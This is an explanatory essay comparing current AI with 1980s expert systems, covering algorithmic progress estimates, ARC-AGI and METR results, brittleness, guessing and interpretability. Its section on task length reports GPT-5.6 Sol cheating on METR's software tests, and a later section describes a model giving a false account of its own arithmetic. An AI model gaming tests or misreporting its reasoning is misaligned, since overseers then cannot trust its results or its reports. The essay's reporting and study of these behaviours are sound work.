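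Brain mapping has so far had almost no direct effect on AI progress. No leading model uses an animal's wiring diagram, or connectome, and no important training method came from one. AI has done more for brain mapping, since the fly and mouse maps would have been impractical without neural networks to trace the fibres.

Estimates of the brain's computing power may have mattered more, through the people who took them seriously. Shane Legg, who predicted around 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s, later co-founded DeepMind. Carlsmith's study grew out of arguments by Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic. Both companies invested heavily in computing power, but neither case proves that such estimates caused the investment in large neural networks.

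## Measuring how much each advance contributed

Since the 1980s, computers have become faster, budgets have grown and algorithms have improved, all at the same time. A 2026 model benefits from all of these changes, so its performance alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Researchers have tried to separate these contributions by running old programs on new machines, removing modern methods one at a time, and fitting formulas to the results of hundreds of models.

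### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a 2020 design needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain error and a 2022 design needs only 10^21, the algorithmic gain is a factor of 10. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain, so a run of 10^23 FLOP with the newer design is equivalent to 10^24 FLOP with the older one.

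Physical compute is in turn the money spent multiplied by the computing power per dollar. According to Epoch AI's recent figures, spending on the leading language models grows 3.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow 3.5 × 1.49 × 3 = 15.6-fold a year.

Because gains from different advances multiply, their shares have to be calculated on a logarithmic scale. If hardware improves tenfold and algorithms a thousandfold, the total gain is 10,000-fold, or four factors of ten. Algorithms account for three of the four, so their share is three-quarters.

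### Old programs on new machines

In *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022), Andrej Karpathy rebuilt one of the published versions of the 1989 digit reader from Yann LeCun's group, a network with 9,760 weights. He could not get the original images, so he used digits from a later collection, shrunk to the original size and in the original numbers, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. His training run took about 90 seconds on a laptop, roughly 3,000 times as fast as the original, which took three days on a Sun workstation.

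The extra speed did not by itself improve accuracy. His copy misread 4.1 per cent of the test digits, and training the old program for longer barely helped. He then added modern methods, including the Adam optimiser, rectified linear units, small random shifts of the images, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. The error fell to 1.6 per cent. Giving the old program about seven times as many digits cut its error from 4.1 to about 2.7 per cent, and combining the modern methods with the larger dataset reduced it to about 1.25 per cent.

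Most of those methods would have been usable in 1989. The original program made 23 passes through the training digits, which took the Sun three days. The improved program made 80 passes, which would have taken about ten days, or ten weeks with seven times the data. One such run was feasible, but nobody could have found the right combination of methods by trial and error when each trial took ten weeks.

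Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) directly compared progress in algorithms and hardware in *The Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. A SAT solver is a program that looks for a way to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The researchers ran solvers about twenty years old on new computers, and new solvers on computers about twenty years old. They concluded that progress in algorithms had at least as much impact as progress in hardware.

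A similar comparison covers programs that find the best solution under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) estimate that better hardware made these programs about 20 times faster over the two decades. On problems whose quantities must be whole numbers, better algorithms made them about 50 times faster again, for a total speedup of about 1,000 times. On the easier problems without that restriction, the algorithmic speedup was about nine times. Both algorithmic figures leave out problems that the old programs couldn't solve in a reasonable time, so they understate the gain.

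Algorithms did well in these fields, but many other fields saw no similar improvement. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced 113 families of algorithms through textbooks and research papers. About half had improved little or not at all. The share that had improved at least as fast as hardware was 30 per cent for problems with a million data items and 43 per cent for problems with a billion.

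The share rises with the size of the problem because a better algorithm often saves more on a larger one. A crude way to sort *n* names takes about *n*² steps, and a good way takes about *n* × log₂ *n*. The good way is about 100 times as fast for a thousand names and about 50,000 times as fast for a million, so no single number describes the improvement for lists of every size. The same complication arises in language models, with larger consequences.

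### Chess, and gains that look linear

A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent should get about three-quarters of the possible score against them. A common rule of thumb is that doubling a chess program's speed adds 50 to 70 rating points. A thousandfold increase in speed is about ten doublings, so it would add 500 to 700 points, and gaining another 500 to 700 would require another thousandfold increase.

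*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) examines progress in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. It attributes between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement in each field to computing, and finds that steady improvement required exponential growth in computing power. Without Moore's law, progress would have been much slower in all five.

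Modern chess algorithms would have greatly improved play on old computers. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke estimated how well Stockfish, a modern chess program, would have played at the speed of earlier computers. He concluded that it could have matched the world champion on a 1994 desktop PC, whereas IBM needed a purpose-built supercomputer to do so in 1997.

### The language-model estimates

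Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early estimate for language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the year of publication. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year or 22,000 times over the period. Physical compute grew about ten-millionfold over the same years, so algorithms contributed a little under two-fifths of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

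Newer models were usually also bigger, so the estimate relies on statistics to separate the two effects. According to a later analysis reported by Gundlach and colleagues, correcting for this overlap could lower the figure by about a factor of ten.

Gundlach's team instead ran experiments in which they removed modern components one at a time from a transformer with 3.6 million weights. Most of these components improved efficiency less than twofold, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM network, but the complete modern network was only 7.9 times as efficient.

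This left a huge gap between 7.9 and 22,000. Their explanation is that the gain depends on scale. When they trained LSTM networks and transformers of increasing size, with up to 29 million weights, the transformer's error fell faster as compute rose. It was 7.9 times as efficient at a high error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Extending the curves to 2023 budgets, and adding an estimate from other research for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their weights for each token, they arrived at these figures:

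| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else measured or estimated | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The second row is Hoffmann's 2022 correction of Kaplan's 2020 scaling law, so some of the measured progress came from fixing an error. Nobody knows how many developers had followed Kaplan's law.

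Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their total across about five orders of magnitude in compute, and it is fragile. If the curves' values at 10^16 FLOP are held fixed and the difference between their slopes is 25 per cent smaller or larger than measured, the total falls to 485 or rises to 35,860, a range that includes the earlier figure of 22,000. Their claim that two changes account for most of the gain held up better in these tests than the size of the gain did. They also left out improvements in training data and everything after 2023.

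Their result also means that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. They considered a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Compared with LSTM networks, the series gains 63 per cent a year in efficiency, because the transformer's lead widens as the computing budget grows, even if nobody invents anything new. The same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that comparison they gain nothing from year to year.

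### Benchmarks and the sixfold estimate

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores rather than errors at predicting text. Most tests are useful for only a short time, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100 per cent. They therefore placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. Each model gets a capability C and each test a difficulty, and a model is expected to score 50 per cent on a test when the two are equal. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that enough other models' results link the tests they did take.

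To separate algorithms from compute, they assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Models from one family share the same algorithms and differ in compute, so their scores reveal k. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

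The estimate is very uncertain because it depends entirely on k. The first two Llama generations imply gains of about fivefold and fourfold a year, but the third implies twentyfold. Allowing for statistical error, the range is from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also assumed that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but they lacked the data to check this. Gundlach's experiments suggest that the assumption is wrong for the transformer, although it may be more accurate for later changes.

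### Data counted as an algorithm

The b in that formula includes better training data, which most estimates of algorithmic progress count along with the algorithms. Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the two in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of progress reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 for data and 3.7 for model design.

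The combined gain is 44 times, or about 1.9 times a year, far below sixfold. All of these designs were transformers, so the experiment left out the change that Gundlach and colleagues found most important. Both studies found that refinements to the transformer have brought little gain at small scale.

Patel and Han argue that the work on designs was worthwhile, mainly because it made large training runs possible. Bigger networks tend to become unstable, exhaust the chips' memory or train too slowly. Measuring savings on a small model does not capture this benefit. Better data may also matter less to a large model, which has room to learn from poor text as well as good.

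### Have algorithms dominated?

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. The published estimates are only partly consistent with his claim about algorithmic progress. The table combines each estimate with Epoch AI's growth rates for spending and price-performance. The comparison is rough because the first two estimates cover 2012 to 2023 and the growth rates are more recent.

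| Source of the algorithm estimate | Gain from algorithms per year | Share: algorithms | Share: spending | Share: price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 31% | 52% | 17% |
| The 2024 estimate | 2.8× | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 52% | 36% | 12% |

Algorithms account for more than half of the progress only under the sixfold estimate, and then only slightly more. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that their share is 60 to 80 per cent. If physical compute grows at Epoch AI's rate, algorithms would have to improve about twelvefold a year to reach 60 per cent. To reach 80 per cent, they would have to improve more than 700-fold a year, which nobody has proposed.

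Kaplan could still be right about his own company. He says that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude have typically been too high. If the compute used in Anthropic's training runs had, hypothetically, only doubled each year, a sixfold annual gain from algorithms would account for 72 per cent of its progress. Kaplan can also see results that Anthropic has not published, but he has no independent check on them and has an obvious interest in his company's research looking productive.

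He also counts reinforcement learning, which the older studies omit because a model's error at predicting text does not reflect it. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan's figures show three successive Claude Sonnet models with almost the same pretraining error but scores of 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining error than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. However, reinforcement learning also requires compute, and reasoning models use much more when they answer, so part of this gain came from hardware.

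The measured gain from better algorithms also depends on the computing budget at which a company compares them. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3. But if it had tried the new algorithms on the 2025 budget, the old ones would have needed only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match them, so the gain would have been 2.5. Davidson thinks this distortion is small when companies compare models a year or less apart, but it is very large over the eleven years that Gundlach's team studied.

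Progress in pretraining has also accelerated. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures that OpenAI released for 13 of its models, all measured on the same private computer code. The models' average error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. More compute, better data and better algorithms could each have contributed, but outsiders can't determine which did. Radar Digital reports that the models' measured capabilities did not speed up by nearly as much.

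These sources are all consistent with algorithms having made compute several times more valuable in the past few years. They do not establish that the same ideas would have helped as much without the growth in compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Today's algorithms in 1985

If algorithms were the main thing missing in the 1980s, today's methods should have achieved a lot on the computers available then. Gundlach and colleagues' measurements start at about the scale a 1980s supercomputer could reach, though they did not study that period. At 10^16 FLOP, which would have taken a Cray-2 about two months at peak speed, they estimate a total algorithmic gain of perhaps 20 times.

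Hardware price-performance has grown by about 80 per cent a year since 1989, a rate that gives a twentyfold improvement in about five years. For a language model trained on a Cray-2, the twentyfold gain from four decades of algorithmic research would therefore have been worth roughly as much as waiting five years for better machines.

A modern transformer trained with 10^16 FLOP would not have been useful. On the curves that Gundlach's team fitted, an LSTM network trained with that much computation has an error equivalent to choosing among about 190 equally likely tokens, compared with about 110 for the transformer. The transformer is better, but a model this uncertain cannot write a coherent paragraph. Hoffmann's rule of about 20 training tokens per weight implies a network of nine million weights trained on 180 million tokens. The weights would have fitted easily into the Cray-2's memory,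 but the training text would have exceeded even IBM's 100 million words of legal documents.

The true gain could be larger or smaller than 20 times for several reasons. The comparison uses an LSTM network of the kind available in 2012, trained with a modern optimiser. The LSTM unit dates from 1997, so designers in 1985 would have started from something worse and gained more than 20 times from today's methods. Nobody has measured how much more.

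On the other hand, assuming two months at peak speed overestimates the available computation. A Cray-2 achieved only 2 per cent of its peak speed on neural networks, which would have yielded about 2 × 10^14 FLOP in two months. The fitted curves suggest that the transformer is only two or three times as efficient as the LSTM network at this scale, and has no advantage at around 10^13 FLOP. These budgets are below the range used to fit the curves, so the exact figures are unreliable.

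A count of FLOP also ignores how quickly a machine can do them. The transformer consists largely of matrix multiplications, which the Cray-2 could run at nearly 90 per cent of its peak speed. A modern design might therefore have trained tens of times faster on that machine than an older design needing the same number of operations. This speedup could be the most valuable thing a designer in 1985 would have gained, though anything like the largest models of 2023 would still have been far out of reach.

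Better algorithms alone would have helped a great deal with narrow tasks in the 1980s, because those tasks need little computing by today's standards. Modern training methods would have cut the errors of LeCun's digit reader by more than half on a workstation of the time, and a modern chess program would have been a sensation. Learning from general text works well only when the model and the dataset are large, so better algorithms alone would have been much less help to someone trying to build a general system in 1985.

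### Why the credit can't be divided neatly

Two inputs are complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. Algorithms and compute are clearly complements in Gundlach and colleagues' figures, where the same set of algorithmic changes yields a gain of about 20 times at 10^16 FLOP and about 3,360 times at 2023 budgets. An analyst would credit the algorithms with the smaller gain if they were assumed to arrive before the hardware, and with the larger gain if they were assumed to arrive after it. The remaining factor of 168 appears only when both are present, and no experiment can assign it to one or the other.

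Data is a complement to both, since extra weights soon stop helping a model that has too little text.

Research works in a similar way, because better algorithms come from people testing ideas on computers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling research labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46, while doubling both labour and computing for experiments makes progress twice as fast. METR had tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing for their experiments, and that accounting for this cuts AI's share to less than half. The exponents are assumptions, but the argument shows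 that estimates of research labour's contribution have the same problem as estimates of algorithms' contribution.

Complementarity supports the argument from better tools because a critic in the 2000s who looked at hardware, algorithms and data separately could reasonably have found each insufficient and then underestimated their combined effect. It also makes the argument less general, since the gains from algorithms have gone mainly to developers with huge budgets. A small team building an AGI on its own may get an algorithmic gain closer to 20 times than to 3,360 times, which is less than it gets from four decades of cheaper chips.

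### What the measure leaves out

Nobody has produced a comparable figure for cognitive science. An experimenter can measure what normalization contributes to a transformer by removing it and retraining the model, but can't rerun the history of convolutional networks without Hubel and Wiesel's discoveries. Their contribution depends on how much later the networks would have been invented without them, if at all. Any method that came from brain research also counts as an algorithm in these studies, so giving cognitive science a separate share would count the same gain twice.

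Cognitive science probably contributed little directly to the efficiency gains in language models between 2012 and 2023, though the evidence is indirect. Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues found came from the transformer, which took very little from psychology, and from a corrected scaling law, which took nothing from it. These measurements don't cover the earlier period when psychologists kept research on neural networks going.

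Effective compute also can't measure the biggest change in AI since the 1980s, the replacement of hand-written rules by learning. The method estimates how much compute an old program would need to match a new one. But an expert system can't improve beyond what its fixed rules cover, so no amount of compute would let R1 predict the next word of a novel. Gundlach and colleagues note that the gain is undefined in such cases. All the figures for algorithmic progress in language models therefore leave out this change and start from neural networks that could already learn.

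## Whether current systems still have the faults of expert systems

Figures for effective compute can't show whether machine learning removed the faults that made people abandon expert systems. If those faults had persisted through four decades of better tools, the tools would be a poor reason for optimism about AGI. Most of the evidence concerns language models, but driverless cars are a good test of brittleness.

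### Knowledge learned from text

Developers of language models do not have to extract knowledge from experts as R1's builders did, and their models cover far more subjects than expert systems did. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, including professional law and college chemistry. MYCIN's 500 rules would have been relevant to a handful of the questions. Random guessing scores 25 per cent on the test, GPT-3 scored 44 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86 per cent in 2023.

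Senator calls this knowledge extensive and easy to access, but warns that it is uncurated and some of it may be wrong. MYCIN's builders worked out its rules with doctors, but nobody could go through trillions of words with experts in the same way.

Text on the web also leaves out what people know about their own workplace. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with existing code, and likens its test tasks to work a new hire or freelancer could do. A company that wanted a language model to do R1's job would still have to tell it about the company's components. Handing over manuals and old orders would be far less work than writing thousands of rules, but someone would have to find out what the manuals omit.

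### Common sense and unfamiliar problems

Lenat's staff wrote everyday facts into Cyc by hand, for example that a large object won't fit into a small container. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed testing such knowledge by asking what a pronoun refers to in pairs of sentences. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" is the suitcase. By 2019 language models given extra training on similar questions were answering more than 90 per cent correctly. But a model might do this by learning which words tend to go together, so researchers also wanted problems unlike anything in the training text.

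ARC Prize, a non-profit, runs a series of such tests. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. These are some of the scores from 2026:

| Model | Month | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.8% |
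| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 nearly mastered the grid puzzles but could hardly play the games, so its skill at one kind of unfamiliar problem did not carry over to another. Some smaller models are still much better at the puzzles than at the games.

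The leading models closed it within months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both models scored below half a per cent. Its review of 160 replays found that models often understood what a single action did but misunderstood how the game worked. They also dropped correct guesses and kept wrong ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 then nearly quadrupled the previous record, partly by translating the games into algebra.

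ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's play with that of about 500 members of the public. At its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure because it reflects how much experience a player needs to learn a game.

ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of AGI. Unlike most real-world situations, the games are small, each action always has the same effect, and each level has a definite goal. ARC Prize scores models on unpublished games, which makes it hard to memorize the answers, but developers may still have trained their models on similar games.

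Mathematics provides stronger evidence that models can go beyond what people already know, whereas an expert system could only combine the rules its builders had supplied. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model was given about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven, mostly from a single prompt. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which limits how well any fast program can approximate the answers to many optimization problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

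OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. Mathematics also suits current training methods unusually well, because a program can check a formal proof. According to the Xena Project, about 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. Success in mathematics does not show that a model has good judgement where no such check exists.

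### How long a task AI can finish

An expert system gave advice or did one fixed job. AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a code editor, now carry out long projects. METR measures how long these projects can be using the 50 per cent time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

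P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon (the value of t at which P is one half) and s determines how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. With invented values of h = 16 hours and s = 1, the agent would succeed on 80 per cent of four-hour tasks and 29 per cent of 40-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, not how long it can work alone. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

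METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes, and by May 2026 it put that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In November METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

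The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took eight hours or longer. Only five were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so the scores of the strongest models depended on very few tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92.

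Equal multiples of the time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than those that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but not the growth since models passed half an hour.

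Cheating is a newer problem, since an expert system had no way of passing a test without doing the work. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. R&D World reports that the model's time horizon is about 11 hours if the cheating attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

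Agents do less well on the messier work inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents affect the company's own research. Using OpenAI's data, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running models that are already trained).

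Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that time horizons badly overstate what agents can do at work. His comparison implies that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives 26.7 hours for the same success rate, though Naam derived this figure from scores on a general index of capabilities, and METR did not measure it. He acknowledges that some tasks at work may be impossible, which would lower any model's success rate. Still, a large gap would probably remain. An agent that completes nearly half of its tasks lasting hours, but reaches 80 per cent only on those lasting minutes, must be failing for reasons other than length.

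Judgement may be one of those reasons. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of their designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because no program can check it.

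### Brittleness

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

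According to Waymo's analysis, cited in the same article, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Unusual closures make up a tiny part of all driving, so a car can be safer than people on average and still do something in a rare situation that hardly any person would do. Human drivers' mistakes are also largely independent of one another, whereas a weakness in Waymo's software can affect every car that runs it.

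Waymo's driverless cars are much less brittle than expert systems were. MYCIN could not represent a symptom that its builders had left out, but a driverless car handles many scenes that no engineer described. The car's failures are rarer, though harder to predict. Waymo's system is also narrow, so its record shows that learning can reduce brittleness in one domain. It does not show that general systems are robust.

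Language models have had trouble with small changes to familiar problems. In 2024 a team at Apple led by Iman Mirzadeh added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such remarks cut accuracy by 65 per cent in the worst-affected model and by about 17 per cent in o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Those models are two years old, and a model that proves famous conjectures is unlikely to make the same mistake.

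The unevenness has outlasted that mistake. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. How long a task takes people is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can do it. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. For example, an agent's code might pass every test but be too poorly organized for a colleague to use.

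### Guessing

MYCIN combined evidence with a formula that counted the same fact several times. The basic training of a language model handles probability better, because the measure of error is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. If "Paris" comes next 70 per cent of the time in some context and "Lyon" 30 per cent, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average error of 0.61. An overconfident model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average error of 1.39, so training pushes its probability for "Paris" back towards 0.7.

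Later training can make a model's confidence less reliable. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but the match was much worse after OpenAI trained it further to follow instructions. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual scoring also encourages guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, more than "I don't know" does. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points.

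The leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions not answered correctly for which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Its November 2026 report *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* gave a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October report *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

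If two models each fail to answer 40 questions out of 100 correctly, a rate of 59 per cent means about 24 false answers and a rate of 4 per cent means about two. The rate does not measure how many questions a model can answer correctly, since a model that declined every question would score zero, the best possible rate. Still, these rates show that language models can avoid frequent guessing. Google has largely trained one model not to guess, at least on questions of fact, while two of its competitors' best models still guess on about half the questions they don't answer correctly.

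### Learning on the job

XCON could not learn from the orders it got wrong, and a typical language model's weights do not change while people use it either. But the model can reread its record of the current task. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra used its own shorthand to note the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and its unfinished plans. When ARC Prize let it run code, it built tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols.

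This is learning in a useful sense, and no ordinary expert system did anything like it. But it depends on the software around the model. At the low effort setting, Astra scored 17.5 per cent when the software kept only its notes, compared with 98 per cent when it preserved its reasoning as well. A person who played a hundred such games would also become a better player, whereas Astra's weights don't change, so it benefits from earlier games only if someone saves the notes and gives them back.

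Changing the weights during use is harder because new learning tends to overwrite the old. *Self-Adapting Language Models*, a 2025 paper by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Adam Zweiger and Jyothish Pari, describes a model that writes out the implications of a passage and then trains on them. Afterwards it correctly answered 47 per cent of questions about the passage without seeing it, compared with 33.5 per cent for a model trained on the passage alone. As the model studied more passages, however, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones, the same fault that DeepMind had tried to cure in 2017 with elastic weight consolidation.

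In practice, most of the learning happens between versions, when developers can use one version's failures to improve the next. OpenAI released GPT-6 in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 eleven weeks later. That is much faster than XCON's engineers could rewrite their rules, but a customer can't count on the next version to fix a particular problem.

### Repairs

DEC paid the full cost of the staff who maintained its expert systems, whereas a language model's developer spreads the cost of upkeep over a huge number of customers, most of whom do no maintenance themselves.

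Individual errors are harder to repair in a language model than in an expert system, though, because the model has no rule to edit. Its developer can add training examples and hope the correction spreads to similar cases without making something else worse, or add an instruction to every request. Waymo has had a similar problem. It had issued two safety recalls by the end of November, and Carscoops reported that one still had no fix.

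Companies also still struggle to fit AI into their work, as they did in the 1980s. Senator cites a finding by the MIT NANDA project that 95 per cent of companies' pilot projects with generative AI were failing. The figure predates the models of 2026, but better models may not help much if the pilots failed because the programs did not fit in with the customer's other systems, as often happened with expert systems.

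### Reasons people can inspect

Expert systems were better at showing how they reached a conclusion than current systems are. The rules that MYCIN displayed left out the medical reasons for them, but they actually determined what the program did next.

A language model can give a fluent explanation that includes all the medical reasons, but the explanation may be false. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The model had learned how people explain addition from text, and had separately learned how to add.

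Developers can look inside the network instead, but they cannot yet read it the way XCON's engineers could read its rules. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts and describe how they fit together. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because developers need to catch and explain misbehaviour in the models they already have. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

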